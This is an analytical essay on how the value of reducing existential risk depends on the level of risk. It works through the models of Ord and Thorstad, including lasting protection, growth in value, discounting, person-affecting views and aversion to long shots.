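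When a project halves the risk in every century, r does not cancel, and the project adds more time if the risk is low to begin with. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that halving a risk of 50% per century raises the average lifespan from two centuries to four, while halving a risk of 1% raises it from 100 centuries to 200. At the sceptic's 0.1%, a lasting halving adds 1,000 centuries, 2,000 times as much as halving the risk for one century.

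If the guest's stay depends on a yearly roll of a die, permanently halving the risk is like doubling the number of sides on the die. Replacing a six-sided die with a twelve-sided one adds six years to the average stay, while replacing a hundred-sided die with a two-hundred-sided one adds a hundred. The gain is larger when the die is already safer because the guest can expect more future rolls, and the lower risk helps at each one.

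When the risk is high, even a lasting reduction can be worth little. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets the risk at 20% per century and finds that cutting it by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of v, while cutting it by 90% is worth 45v. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the same two cuts would be worth 111v and 9,000v.

A permanent 90% cut removes nine times as much risk as a permanent 10% cut but is worth 81 times as much. If both cuts were temporary, the larger would be worth only nine times as much. Lasting reductions have increasing returns. If the risk starts at 1% per century, halving it for good adds 100 expected centuries, halving it again adds 200, and a third halving adds 400. If each halving cost the same, the later ones would be more cost-effective.

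As f approaches 1, the value grows without limit, and removing all risk forever is infinitely valuable. This is true even if the risk was already tiny and each century is only just worth having. One reader of Thorstad's work called this the "repugnant solution", since any act that removed all risk forever would be better than almost anything else. Worse, an act with only a minute chance of doing so would also have infinite expected value.

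Thorstad replies that he knows of no proposed project that could eliminate the risk for all time. He adds that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space, that giving so much weight to tiny chances can be criticized as fanaticism, and that decision theory for infinite values is still unsettled. The infinite value also depends on the model having no last century. If humanity stayed on Earth and the planet remained habitable for another billion years, removing all risk could add at most ten million centuries. A one-in-a-trillion chance of adding that much time would be worth less than nine hours of human existence.

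### How long can protection last?

Ord thinks that some existential risk work has lasting effects, and Sittler quotes three of his examples. Surviving the rise of nuclear weapons involved developments in arms control that might apply to other dangers. Foundational research on existential risk should help people set priorities and should apply to many risks. Stable institutions for dealing with risks as they arise could be useful far into the future.

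Thorstad accepts that people might found institutions that protect against existential risk for several centuries. But in the constant-risk model, even removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N·v, so an institution that gave perfect protection for five centuries would be worth 5v. Thorstad says that to get astronomical value from lasting reductions, one would have to imagine that today's institutions will still exist, or "spawn descendants", millions of years from now.

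He gives no data on how long institutions last, but his doubt is reasonable, because an institution needs staff, money and political support in every generation. Knowledge may last longer. The phonetic alphabet has outlasted all the states that first used it by thousands of years. Foundational research therefore has the best chance of lasting among Ord's three candidates, although knowing how to reduce a risk does little for a generation that does not act on that knowledge.

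It also matters where the risk comes from. In the interview, Ord suggested that there may be only a limited number of risks. If ten dangers each made up a tenth of the risk in every century, permanently ending one would cut the risk in every later century by 10%. But if Bostrom's urn never runs out, only protection that works against dangers nobody has yet thought of would lower the risk in every century.

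A lasting reduction in risk must also be one that would not have happened anyway. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord warns that many improvements that seem permanent would have happened later anyway. For example, a scientist who makes a discovery has usually only brought it forward, because another scientist would have made it later.

The constant-risk model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an institution cuts the risk from r to r′ = (1 − f)r for good, but other people would have founded it a century later. Founding it now gives humanity a future worth v/r′. Waiting gives it the present century, worth v, and then a chance of 1 − r of having that same future. The gain from acting now is

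v/r′ − [v + (1 − r)v/r′] = v(r/r′ − 1) = [f/(1 − f)]·v

The level of risk cancels again, so bringing forward a permanent halving of the risk by one century is worth exactly one century, whether the risk is 50% or 0.1%. At a risk of 0.1%, the project is worth a thousand centuries only if nobody would ever have achieved the same reduction without it.

Ord thinks the best candidates for lasting changes are cases of *lock-in*, where later generations cannot change some feature of society. If humanity's values or institutions are going to be locked in, improving them beforehand could matter for millions of years. But lock-in is also dangerous, because a bad institution that nobody can remove is one of the existential catastrophes people are trying to prevent.

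### Protection that fades

Most protection probably lasts longer than a century but not forever. Suppose a fraction s of its effect carries over from each century to the next. If s is 0.9, a project that removes 1% of this century's risk also removes 0.9% of the next century's and 0.81% of the following century's.

When f is small, one can value the cut in each century separately and add up the results. The cut in this century is worth f·v. In the next century, the protection has only a share s of its strength, and humanity has only a 1 − r chance of being there to benefit, so that cut is worth s(1 − r)·f·v today. Each further century brings another factor of s(1 − r). This is a geometric series, and its total is about

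f·v/[1 − s(1 − r)]

If s is 0, the formula gives f·v, the value of a temporary reduction. If s is 1, it gives f·v/r, the value of a small permanent one. The table gives the results for values of s in between, as multiples of f·v.

| Share of strength kept each century | Time to lose half its strength | Risk of 20% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 century | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
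| 0.9 | 6.6 centuries | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 centuries | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 1 | never | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |

When s is 0.9, the value cannot exceed 10f·v, however low the risk is. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% makes permanent protection ten times as valuable but this fading protection only 8% more valuable.

Protection helps until it fades or humanity goes extinct, whichever comes first. At a risk of 20%, extinction usually comes first, so it makes little difference whether an institution lasts for ten centuries or ten thousand. At a risk of 0.1%, fading comes first, and making the protection permanent raises its value from 9.9f·v to 1,000f·v. The dispute between Ord and Thorstad about how long institutions last therefore matters most to people who think the risk is low.

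The cap disappears if even a little of the protection is permanent. In his chapter on trajectories, Ord allows for effects that shrink and then stay at the smaller size. Suppose 99% of a project's effect fades with s at 0.9 and the remaining 1% is permanent. At a risk of 20%, the permanent part adds only 0.05f·v. At 0.1% it adds 10f·v, about as much as the fading part, and at 0.01% it adds 100f·v.

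A 1% chance that all of the protection is permanent would have the same value. Someone who thinks the risk is very low could therefore be almost sure that an institution will fade and still find that most of its expected value comes from the small chance that it won't. People who worry about fanaticism will be uncomfortable with that.

### Cumulative risk

Thorstad thinks some famous estimates assume lasting reductions without making this clear. His main example is a calculation Nick Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lifespans of a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

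Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this calculation works only for *cumulative risk*, the chance that humanity goes extinct at some point in the billion years. Cumulative risk corresponds to R in the trivial model, and over ten million centuries it is practically 100% for almost any ordinary estimate of r.

Lowering the risk of extinction over the next billion years by a millionth of a percentage point means giving humanity a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long. Even that small chance would require keeping the risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for ten million centuries. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% per century would have to imagine permanently cutting it by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Thorstad adds that people alive now can affect the risk in this century and perhaps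 the next few, but have little control over it after that.

The best reply to Thorstad is that Bostrom's calculation also works for a single century, provided an average of 10¹⁶ lives would follow if humanity survived it. Removing a millionth of a percentage point from this century's risk would then save a hundred million lives on average, even if the risk in later centuries stayed the same. In his chapter, Ord makes the general point that a project that raises the chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%, however long that future is.

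This answers the charge that Bostrom must be relying on cumulative risk. But the average has to be as high as he says, and in the constant-risk model it usually isn't. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity lasts an average of five more centuries if it survives, and Bostrom's tiny cut in risk saves 50 lives. At 0.1%, it saves 10,000. Even at one in ten million, humanity would last an average of about 6.3 million centuries within the billion-year limit, and the cut would save 63 million lives, still fewer than Bostrom's hundred million.

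The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous later centuries will be. Sittler quotes Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which argues that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years. A 1% chance would make the average future at least 100,000 centuries long, so Bostrom's cut would save at least a million lives. Sittler is not persuaded, because a probability far below 1% is not overconfident if the urn never runs out. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) is closer to Beckstead's view, arguing in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a low chance of the risk falling close to zero would keep the expected value extremely large.

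Thorstad's objection is stronger against estimates that do assume the risk is reduced in every century. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. According to Thorstad, they counted this reduction in every future century. Using one of their three estimates of the biological risk and a total risk of 1% per century from all sources, he calculates that the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If it worked for only one century, the cost would rise to between $1,800 and $5,000.

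A small permanent cut in risk is worth 1/r times as much as a temporary one, where r is the total risk. The permanent cut is therefore worth a hundred times as much when the total risk is 1%, but only five times as much when it is 20%. So the lower the risk, the more an estimate can go wrong by assuming that protection lasts.

### Growing value

Like lasting protection, a temporary reduction in risk can be worth more when the risk is low. This can happen if later centuries are worth more than this one, because more people are alive or because they live longer and better lives.

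*High risk, low reward* begins with linear growth, in which the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and the hundredth 100v. Surviving this century is then worth

v[1 + 2(1 − r) + 3(1 − r)² + …] = v/r²

With constant value, it was worth v/r. The extra factor of 1/r appears because a longer future has more centuries and its later centuries are also more valuable. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f·r, so it is worth

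f·r × v/r² = f·v/r

Thorstad also considers quadratic growth, in which the hundredth century is worth 10,000v. The project is then worth f·v(2 − r)/r², or roughly 2f·v/r² when the risk is low. With cubic growth, the hundredth century is worth 1,000,000v, and the project is worth f·v(6 − 6r + r²)/r³. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk in each case.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
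|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth makes the work more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds the least value when the risk is high. Under linear growth, the project is worth a hundred times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%. Under quadratic growth, it is worth about 11,000 times more, and under cubic growth more than a million times. Thorstad concludes that pessimists about risk cannot rescue the astronomical value thesis by being optimistic about growth. If the risk is low, though, the table supports the thesis, provided growth continues for long enough.

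It is also unclear how much value itself would grow. Ord considers it plausible that a civilisation's value would grow in proportion to its size, but he notes that people disagree. Economic growth is a poor measure of growth in value. Thorstad observes that Elon Musk is over a million times richer than he is, but Musk's well-being is not a million times higher.

### Space settlement and exponential growth

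Cubic growth has a physical basis. If humanity spreads out from Earth in all directions at a fixed speed, the volume of space it has settled grows with the cube of time. If each settled planet adds the same value every century, total value per century also grows cubically. Ord points out that a planet might instead provide a fixed stock of resources that people can use only once. Value per century would then depend on how many new planets humanity reaches in that century, which grows only with the square of time.

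Under cubic growth, any constant risk of extinction still keeps the expected value of the future finite. The chance of survival falls by the same proportion every century, while the proportional growth in value slows. The second century is worth eight times as much as the first, but the hundred-and-first is worth only 3% more than the hundredth. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected contribution of each century rises until the thirteenth, then declines because the falling chance of survival outweighs the growth in value.

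The table assumes that this expansion starts immediately. Thorstad doubts that humanity would keep expanding in every direction for so long, and some population models suggest that the population will shrink instead. He also points out that a delay makes the growth much less useful. If settlement begins fifty centuries from now, the chance of surviving until then is about one in 70,000 at a risk of 20% per century, but 95% at a risk of 0.1%. A delay would therefore widen the gap between pessimists and sceptics further.

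Exponential growth is different because its proportional rate stays constant. If value grows by a fraction w per century, each century's expected contribution is (1 + w)(1 − r) times that of the century before. If that product is below 1, the contributions shrink and the total is finite. Otherwise, they never shrink and the total is infinite. At a risk of 0.1%, growth of 1% per century, far slower than economies grow today, makes the total infinite. At a risk of 50%, value would have to at least double every century. World population more than tripled in the past century.

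Such growth cannot go on forever. Thorstad calculates that if income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 11,000 years. Sittler writes that current physics rules out indefinite exponential growth, and that cubic growth is the best humanity can hope for in the long run.

A limited period of growth has a much smaller effect. Sittler considers a risk of 10% per century and a population that grows by 11% per century, just fast enough to offset the risk, for fifteen centuries. The population would end up nearly five times as large, which he thinks Earth alone might sustain. Halving this century's risk would then add the equivalent of about 0.8 centuries at the present population, compared with about 0.4 over the same period without growth, so growth roughly doubles the value of the work. Sittler's own figure is about eight centuries, but he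 leaves out a factor of r, the 10% risk.

Limited growth also removes most of the advantage of a low risk. Suppose value grows linearly for ten centuries and then stays at 10v. A temporary reduction is worth f·v[1 − (1 − r)¹⁰]/r, which cannot exceed 10f·v. A 10% cut is worth 0.45v at a risk of 20%, 0.96v at 1% and just under 1v at 0.1%. Value would have to keep growing for hundreds of centuries for a temporary reduction to be worth much more at 0.1% than at 1%.

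## When does a lower risk make the work less valuable?

In the constant-risk model, only extinction can end the future, so a risk ten times lower gives humanity a future ten times longer, which is why r cancels. But other things may limit how much the future counts. The time available may run out. People may care less about distant centuries, or only about those already alive, or they may refuse to act on small chances of large benefits. If so, the value of the future no longer grows in proportion as the risk falls, and the ordinary view that smaller risks matter less can be right.

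### A fixed end

Suppose the Earth will become uninhabitable after T centuries, counting this one, and humanity cannot leave. Surviving this century is then worth

v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹] = v[1 − (1 − r)ᵀ]/r

Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so it is worth

v[1 − (1 − r)ᵀ]

Since (1 − r)ᵀ is the chance of surviving all T centuries, the expression in brackets is the chance of going extinct before the deadline. Making this century safe adds a century to the future only if humanity would otherwise have died out before the deadline.

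A lower risk also makes skipping a roll less valuable for the guest whose stay depends on a yearly roll of a die, if the lease allows only ten more years after this one. With a six-sided die, skipping this year's roll adds about ten months to the expected stay, because the guest will probably have to leave before the lease runs out. With a hundred-sided die, it adds only five weeks.

The table shows the value of removing all of this century's risk for different deadlines.

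| Time available | Risk of 20% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.89v | 0.10v | 0.01v | 0.001v |
| 10,000 years | 1v | 0.63v | 0.10v | 0.01v |
| 1 million years | 1v | 1v | 1v | 0.63v |
| 1 billion years | 1v | 1v | 1v | 1v |

The deadline starts to matter when it comes sooner than humanity could otherwise expect to go extinct. Once the risk r is far below 1/T, the value is close to v·r·T, so it is roughly proportional to the risk.

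The Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, or ten million centuries. If humanity can last no longer than that, removing this century's risk is worth almost exactly v at a risk of one in 10,000 per century, 0.63v at one in 10 million and 0.01v at one in a billion. Hardly anyone thinks the total risk is low enough for this limit to matter. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord put the risk from natural causes alone at around one in 10,000 per century.

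Ord points out that people who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could survive at least a thousand times as long as the Earth will stay habitable. Removing this century's risk would then be worth nearly all of v, even if that risk were one in a billion.

A sceptic who wants to use this argument needs a much earlier deadline. For example, they might think that something will settle humanity's fate within a thousand years, whatever anyone does now. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has extended Ord's model so that the sum can stop at any known last period. At a risk of 0.1% per century, a deadline in a thousand years reduces the value of removing this century's risk by 99%. But the sceptic would have to justify the deadline separately, because a low risk of extinction is not a reason to expect one.

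A deadline also makes a lasting reduction most valuable when the risk is intermediate. With 10,000 years available, permanently halving the risk adds about 5 centuries to humanity's expected survival if the risk is 20% per century, 20 centuries if it is 2.5%, 15 if it is 1% and 2.4 if it is 0.1%. The gain is small at 20% because humanity will probably die out early even if the risk is halved, and small at 0.1% because humanity already has a 90% chance of reaching the deadline. Ord said there was no sweet spot between high and low risk, but here the gain is largest at a risk of about 2.5 divided by the number of centuries before the deadline.

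### Caring less about later centuries

Cost-benefit analyses typically discount future costs and gains by 3–7% a year, according to Giving What We Can's *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* (2013). Some of this discounting is for reasons other than time itself, such as that an extra pound matters less to richer people or that a promised benefit may never arrive. *Pure time preference* is any discounting that remains after all such adjustments, which gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. Ord writes in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that almost all philosophers set it at zero, whereas the default in economics is a positive rate such as 1% a year.

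Suppose people divide the value of each century by a further factor of 1 + d for every century they have to wait. Surviving this century is then worth

v[1 + (1 − r)/(1 + d) + (1 − r)²/(1 + d)² + …] = v(1 + d)/(r + d)

Multiplying by f·r gives the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk:

f·v·r(1 + d)/(r + d)

If d is zero, this equals f·v, as before. A rate of 1% a year compounds to a factor of 2.7 over a century, so d is about 1.7. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth 0.28v if the risk is 20% and 0.0016v if it is 0.1%. The first is equivalent to 28 years of human existence at its present value, and the second to about eight weeks. Removing the higher risk, which is 200 times as large, is therefore worth about 180 times as much.

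Much lower rates also make a difference.

| Discount rate per year | Risk of 20% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1v | 1v | 1v |
| 0.001% | 1.00v | 0.91v | 0.50v |
| 0.01% | 0.96v | 0.50v | 0.09v |
| 0.1% | 0.72v | 0.10v | 0.01v |
| 1% | 0.28v | 0.016v | 0.0016v |

Pure time preference has the same effect as an extra risk of extinction that no project can reduce. A real risk of 20% per century lowers the expected value of later benefits by about 0.22% a year. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad suggests that some opponents of longtermism could therefore rely on high risk instead of pure time preference, which many philosophers find hard to justify. Sceptics who think the risk is low cannot do this, because a risk of 0.1% per century lowers the value of later benefits by only 0.001% a year. Almost all of their discounting would have to come from pure time preference.

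Ord says most philosophers see any bias towards the present as unfair. He also shows how extreme a 1% discount rate is over long periods. Damage that began in 500 years and lasted for a billion years would be only about 0.7 times as bad as a single year of the same damage today. Someone in Tutankhamun's Egypt who discounted at 1% a year would have valued one year of life in their own time above a hundred trillion years of life now.

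Giving What We Can accepts discounting for financial assets but thinks it quite inappropriate for gains in health and welfare. The constant-risk model discounts only for the chance of catastrophe, which is what Ord recommends in *The Precipice*, according to *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Perhaps the best defence of pure time preference appeals to family ties. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, asks whether a generation may likewise favour the generations closest to it, which he calls "discounting for kinship". He defends the idea against objections from Parfit and argues that several apparent limitations largely do not apply to social discounting.

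This defence avoids the charge of unfairness better than a bare preference for earlier dates. However, it may not help the sceptic much. Partiality towards one's children doesn't make strangers worthless, so the weight given to later generations should presumably level off at some point above zero. Suppose people give this century full weight and every later century a constant weight w. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

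f·v[r + w(1 − r)]

If w is a tenth, removing the whole risk is worth 0.28v at a risk of 20%, 0.101v at 0.1% and 0.100v at 0.01%. The work loses most of its value as the risk falls from 20%, but below about 1% the level of risk hardly matters. The value keeps falling with the risk only if the weight approaches zero in the distant future, and kinship gives no obvious reason for that. Someone unsure of the right discount rate should also give distant centuries more weight than their average rate implies, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed.

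Pure time preference makes existential risk work less valuable relative to projects whose benefits arrive soon, but Ord shows that it makes no difference when the alternative is a permanent improvement in the quality of life. Suppose a new technology would multiply everyone's well-being by k forever, but humanity would have only a chance s of surviving its introduction. If the future is worth V without the technology, its expected value with the technology is s·k·V, so taking the risk is better when s is greater than 1/k. The discount rate affects only V, which cancels out. Doubling the quality of life forever would therefore justify an immediate extinction risk of up to 50% at any discount rate. Discounting at 1% a year weakens the case for preventing extinction rather than curing diseases now, but not the case for preventing extinction rather than making life permanently better.

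### Counting only people alive today

On a *person-affecting view*, an act is good only if it is good for someone who exists anyway. Creating happy people adds nothing. Extinction would still be terrible, because everyone alive would die early, but the loss would be roughly the same however long humanity might otherwise have lasted. It is like the £300,000 house, whose price stays the same whatever the odds of a fire. If L is the value of the years that people alive today have left, removing a fraction f of the risk is worth

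f·r·L

The value is proportional to r, so halving a 0.1% risk is worth a two-hundredth as much as halving a 20% risk.

Existential risk work may still be worth doing when the risk is low. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) roughly estimated that if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all, given a population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk. His model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

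Using single numbers instead of ranges gives a lower cost. The programme cuts one year's risk from 100 to 99 in a million, which saves an average of 247,000 years of life at about $4,000 each. Lewis's mean is probably higher because cases in which the programme achieves very little can greatly raise an average of costs.

Lewis concludes that preventing extinction compares badly with the best work in global health but well with extra spending on healthcare in rich countries. This depends on the risk being 1%. If the same money removed the same fraction of a 0.1% risk, his mean cost per year of life would rise to $92,000. At Ord's estimate of one in six, it would fall to about $550. On a person-affecting view, people need to settle how large the risk is before they can decide whether to fund the work.

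A reader of Lewis's post quoted estimates from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's study of biological threats. Their survey-based model gives a cost of $770 to $30,000 per year of life saved with a discount rate of 1% a year, and $1,300 to $52,000 with a rate of 5%. They regard anything under $100,000 as reasonable by the standards of rich countries. But they say the work is cost-effective if the risk is above 0.0001 per year, or about 1% per century. The sceptic's risk of one in a thousand per century is a tenth of that threshold.

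Another reader thought Lewis's estimate was too pessimistic because the work also prevents smaller disasters. Measures against a pandemic that could kill everyone would also help against one that could kill a hundred million people, which is much more likely. The reader would not be surprised if this made the work ten times as valuable. This benefit is a good reason for a sceptic to support some of the work, though its size depends on how likely those smaller disasters are.

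Person-affecting views also face a problem about who counts. If only people alive now matter, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms nobody who counts. Lewis notes that some versions avoid this by counting everyone who will exist regardless of what we do. But the researcher Carl Shulman replied that even small actions change who meets whom and when they conceive children, so almost nobody in the distant future will exist regardless of what we do. These versions would therefore have to consider how many people will exist rather than which ones.

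In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that person-affecting views often have counterintuitive implications for lives of suffering. If creating a happy person is neutral because that person would not otherwise exist, creating a miserable one should be neutral for the same reason, which few people accept. One can reply that future misery counts and future happiness doesn't, but another of Lewis's readers pointed out that someone who took this seriously might want humanity to go extinct so that nobody suffers in future.

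None of these objections proves that future people count as much as present people, but the sceptic's argument works only if they count for nothing. If they count a tenth as much as people alive today, the value of the work is again f·v[r + w(1 − r)], with w = 0.1, which hardly depends on r when r is small.

### Long shots

If this century's extinction risk is 20%, a project that cuts it by a tenth has a one-in-50 chance of preventing extinction, with five centuries at stake on average. If the risk is 0.01%, the chance is one in 100,000, with 10,000 centuries at stake. The expected value is 0.1v in both cases, but at the lower risk the project will almost certainly make no difference. Because the expected values are equal, even a slight dislike of long shots makes the cut in the higher risk look better.

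Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find a consistent attitude to such gambles. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1%. After accepting 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

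Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts every swap *reckless*, because they will give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. They call someone who refuses at some point *timid*, because no prize, however large, would make up for a slight fall in probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Maximising expected value with no upper limit on the value of the future is reckless, which is a more exact form of the worry about fanaticism. The sceptic would have to defend timidity, or at least some aversion to long shots.

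One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value or on *utility*, the number that decision theorists assign to an outcome to represent how much it should count in a gamble. Suppose each further century adds 1% less than the one before. Even an endless future is then worth no more than 100v, and removing this century's risk is worth 0.96v at a risk of 20% but only 0.09v at 0.1%. The arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate of about 0.01% a year, but here later centuries count for less because humanity has already had so many good ones, not because they come later.

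The main objection is that the value of helping people would then depend on things that have nothing to do with them. Beckstead and Thomas say that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not be trivial just because wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago. The same applies to humanity's own past. If each of its first 2,000 centuries had used up 1% of the remaining value, the next century would be worth about two billionths of the first. We could avoid this by counting only from today, but people in the next century could also start counting from their own time, and they would then disagree with us about how much their future is worth.

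A gentler series of choices also counts against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An adjustment would make it save 10,000 when it works, except that 1% of those times it would save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such adjustments, each multiplying the usual number saved by ten and lowering the number saved in the bad case by one, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid view may imply that this is no better than the original machine, even though every adjustment improved it.

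Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. Philosophers call this *Nicolausian discounting*, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. With a threshold of one in 10,000, a 10% cut in a 0.01% risk is worth nothing, while the same cut in a 20% risk keeps its full value.

That threshold seems far too high, since people wear seat belts even though the chance of dying on a single car journey is much lower than one in 100,000. A lower threshold would not rule out the project as a whole, but it might rule out any one donor's contribution. Someone who paid a millionth of the cost might have only a one-in-100-billion chance of making the difference.

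A deeper problem is that the answer depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas note that "ten years of happy life" can be treated as one likely outcome or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each extremely improbable. Extinction risk can similarly be divided by year. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction this century is about one in 10 million for each year. If the threshold is one in a million, the project matters when one considers the whole century but not when one considers any single year.

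Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, *tail discounting*, which ignores the best and worst possible outcomes except to break ties. If the threshold is 0.1%, a 0.01% risk of immediate extinction lies in the bottom tail and hardly counts, but a 20% risk does count. This version no longer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes, but they think it leads to an especially extreme kind of timidity.

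Many people who prefer malaria work to existential risk work probably just want to be reasonably sure that their money does some good, and have no limit or threshold in mind. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy calls this *difference-making* risk aversion. She distinguishes it from a special concern with avoiding the worst outcomes, and from *ambiguity aversion*, which is caution when the probabilities are unknown. Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes is a reason to take an unlikely extinction seriously, just as a careful owner insures a house, but someone who hates to waste money wouldn't buy insurance that will almost certainly never pay out.

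Duffy estimates how far these attitudes change the value of donations. Judged by expected value, the more speculative of her long-term existential risk projects averts at least 100,000 years of ill health or early death, or the equivalent, for every $1,000 spent. With moderate difference-making risk aversion, the same project is far worse than doing nothing, because it might also make a catastrophe more likely. The Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, scores within the same order of magnitude in both cases. These estimates don't show that donors ought to be averse to making no difference. *Rethink’s CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes Duffy's work, notes that the series explores what would follow if people preferred alternatives to expected value, as some may.

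Even modest risk aversion makes some existential risk work unattractive. Someone who maximises expected value would choose any chance above 1% of saving 1,000 people over saving ten people for certain. Duffy finds that a donor who would need a 3% chance to make that choice would not fund any of the existential risk projects she considered.

With the same preference, the cancellation in Ord's model no longer holds, even for projects that cannot backfire. A simple way to represent the preference is to raise every probability to the power of 1.31, which turns 3% into 1%, before multiplying by the stakes. If we treat the centuries at stake as certain, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is then worth 0.029v, and a 10% cut in a 0.01% risk is worth about a tenth as much, 0.0027v.

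The main objection to this attitude is that it can lead people to choose what is worse for the world. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that it violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one should prefer an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a village has 10 working wells or none. One charity will drill 10 more whatever happens. Another will drill 21, but only if the toss leaves the village with none. Supporting the first charity gives the village an even chance of having 10 or 20 wells. Supporting the second gives it an even chance of having 10 or 21, which is better. But a donor who is averse enough to making no difference will choose the first.

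Greaves and colleagues also show that people with this attitude can defeat their own aims as a group. Suppose ten donors each have a different number from one to ten. Each can either save one life for certain or save twenty if a ten-sided die, rolled once for the whole group, lands on their number. Cautious donors would all take the certain life and save ten people in total, even though they would have been sure to save twenty if they had all gambled.

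This second problem is less serious for existential risk. In the dice game, one donor's success makes up for the failure of the others, but extinction threatens everyone at once. Even if the whole world worked together to cut a 0.01% risk by 10%, it would have only a one-in-100,000 chance of making any difference. Pooling efforts therefore reassures donors who dislike long shots much less than it does in the dice game.

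## What if the risk is high now and will fall later?

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the constant-risk model was the obvious place to start, but that he suspects models in which the risk falls are more realistic. If the risk is high now and low later, a higher risk today makes reducing it more important, as most people expect, and the work can have "overwhelming value".

To see why, we can separate this century's risk from later risk. Suppose the risk is r this century and q in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, so removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

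f·r × v/q = f·v·(r/q)

The value of halving this century's extinction risk, measured in centuries, is half of that risk divided by the risk in each later century. In the constant-risk model the two risks are equal and cancel, which leaves half a century. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving today's risk is worth 100 centuries. If it is 2% today and 0.1% later, halving it is worth ten centuries. The value is now proportional to today's risk because the expected length of the future after this century no longer depends on it.

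### Several dangerous centuries

This century is unlikely to be the only dangerous one. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that humanity will be tested "over the next few centuries". The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a *time of perils*. The term now refers to the hypothesis that risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period.

*High risk, low reward* models this with N dangerous centuries, including the present one, which each carry a risk of r. The risk in every later century is q. Once humanity reaches the safe period, its future is worth

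V_SAFE = v(1 − q)/q

Surviving this century secures the present century, gives humanity a chance at the other dangerous ones, and gives it a chance of (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ of reaching safety. It is therefore worth

v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹] + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·V_SAFE

The series in the brackets adds up to [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r. Multiplying everything by f·r, the extra chance of survival, gives the value of the project:

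f·v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·f·V_SAFE

The term before the plus sign is the gain within the dangerous period. The bracket in it is the chance that humanity would go extinct before the period ends, so the term cannot exceed f·v. It equals what the project would be worth if the world were certain to end after N centuries.

The term after the plus sign is the gain from reaching safety. The project brings about a safe future only if this century's danger would otherwise have killed everyone, the project prevents that, and humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The formula multiplies the probabilities of these three events, r, f and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, by the value of the safe period.

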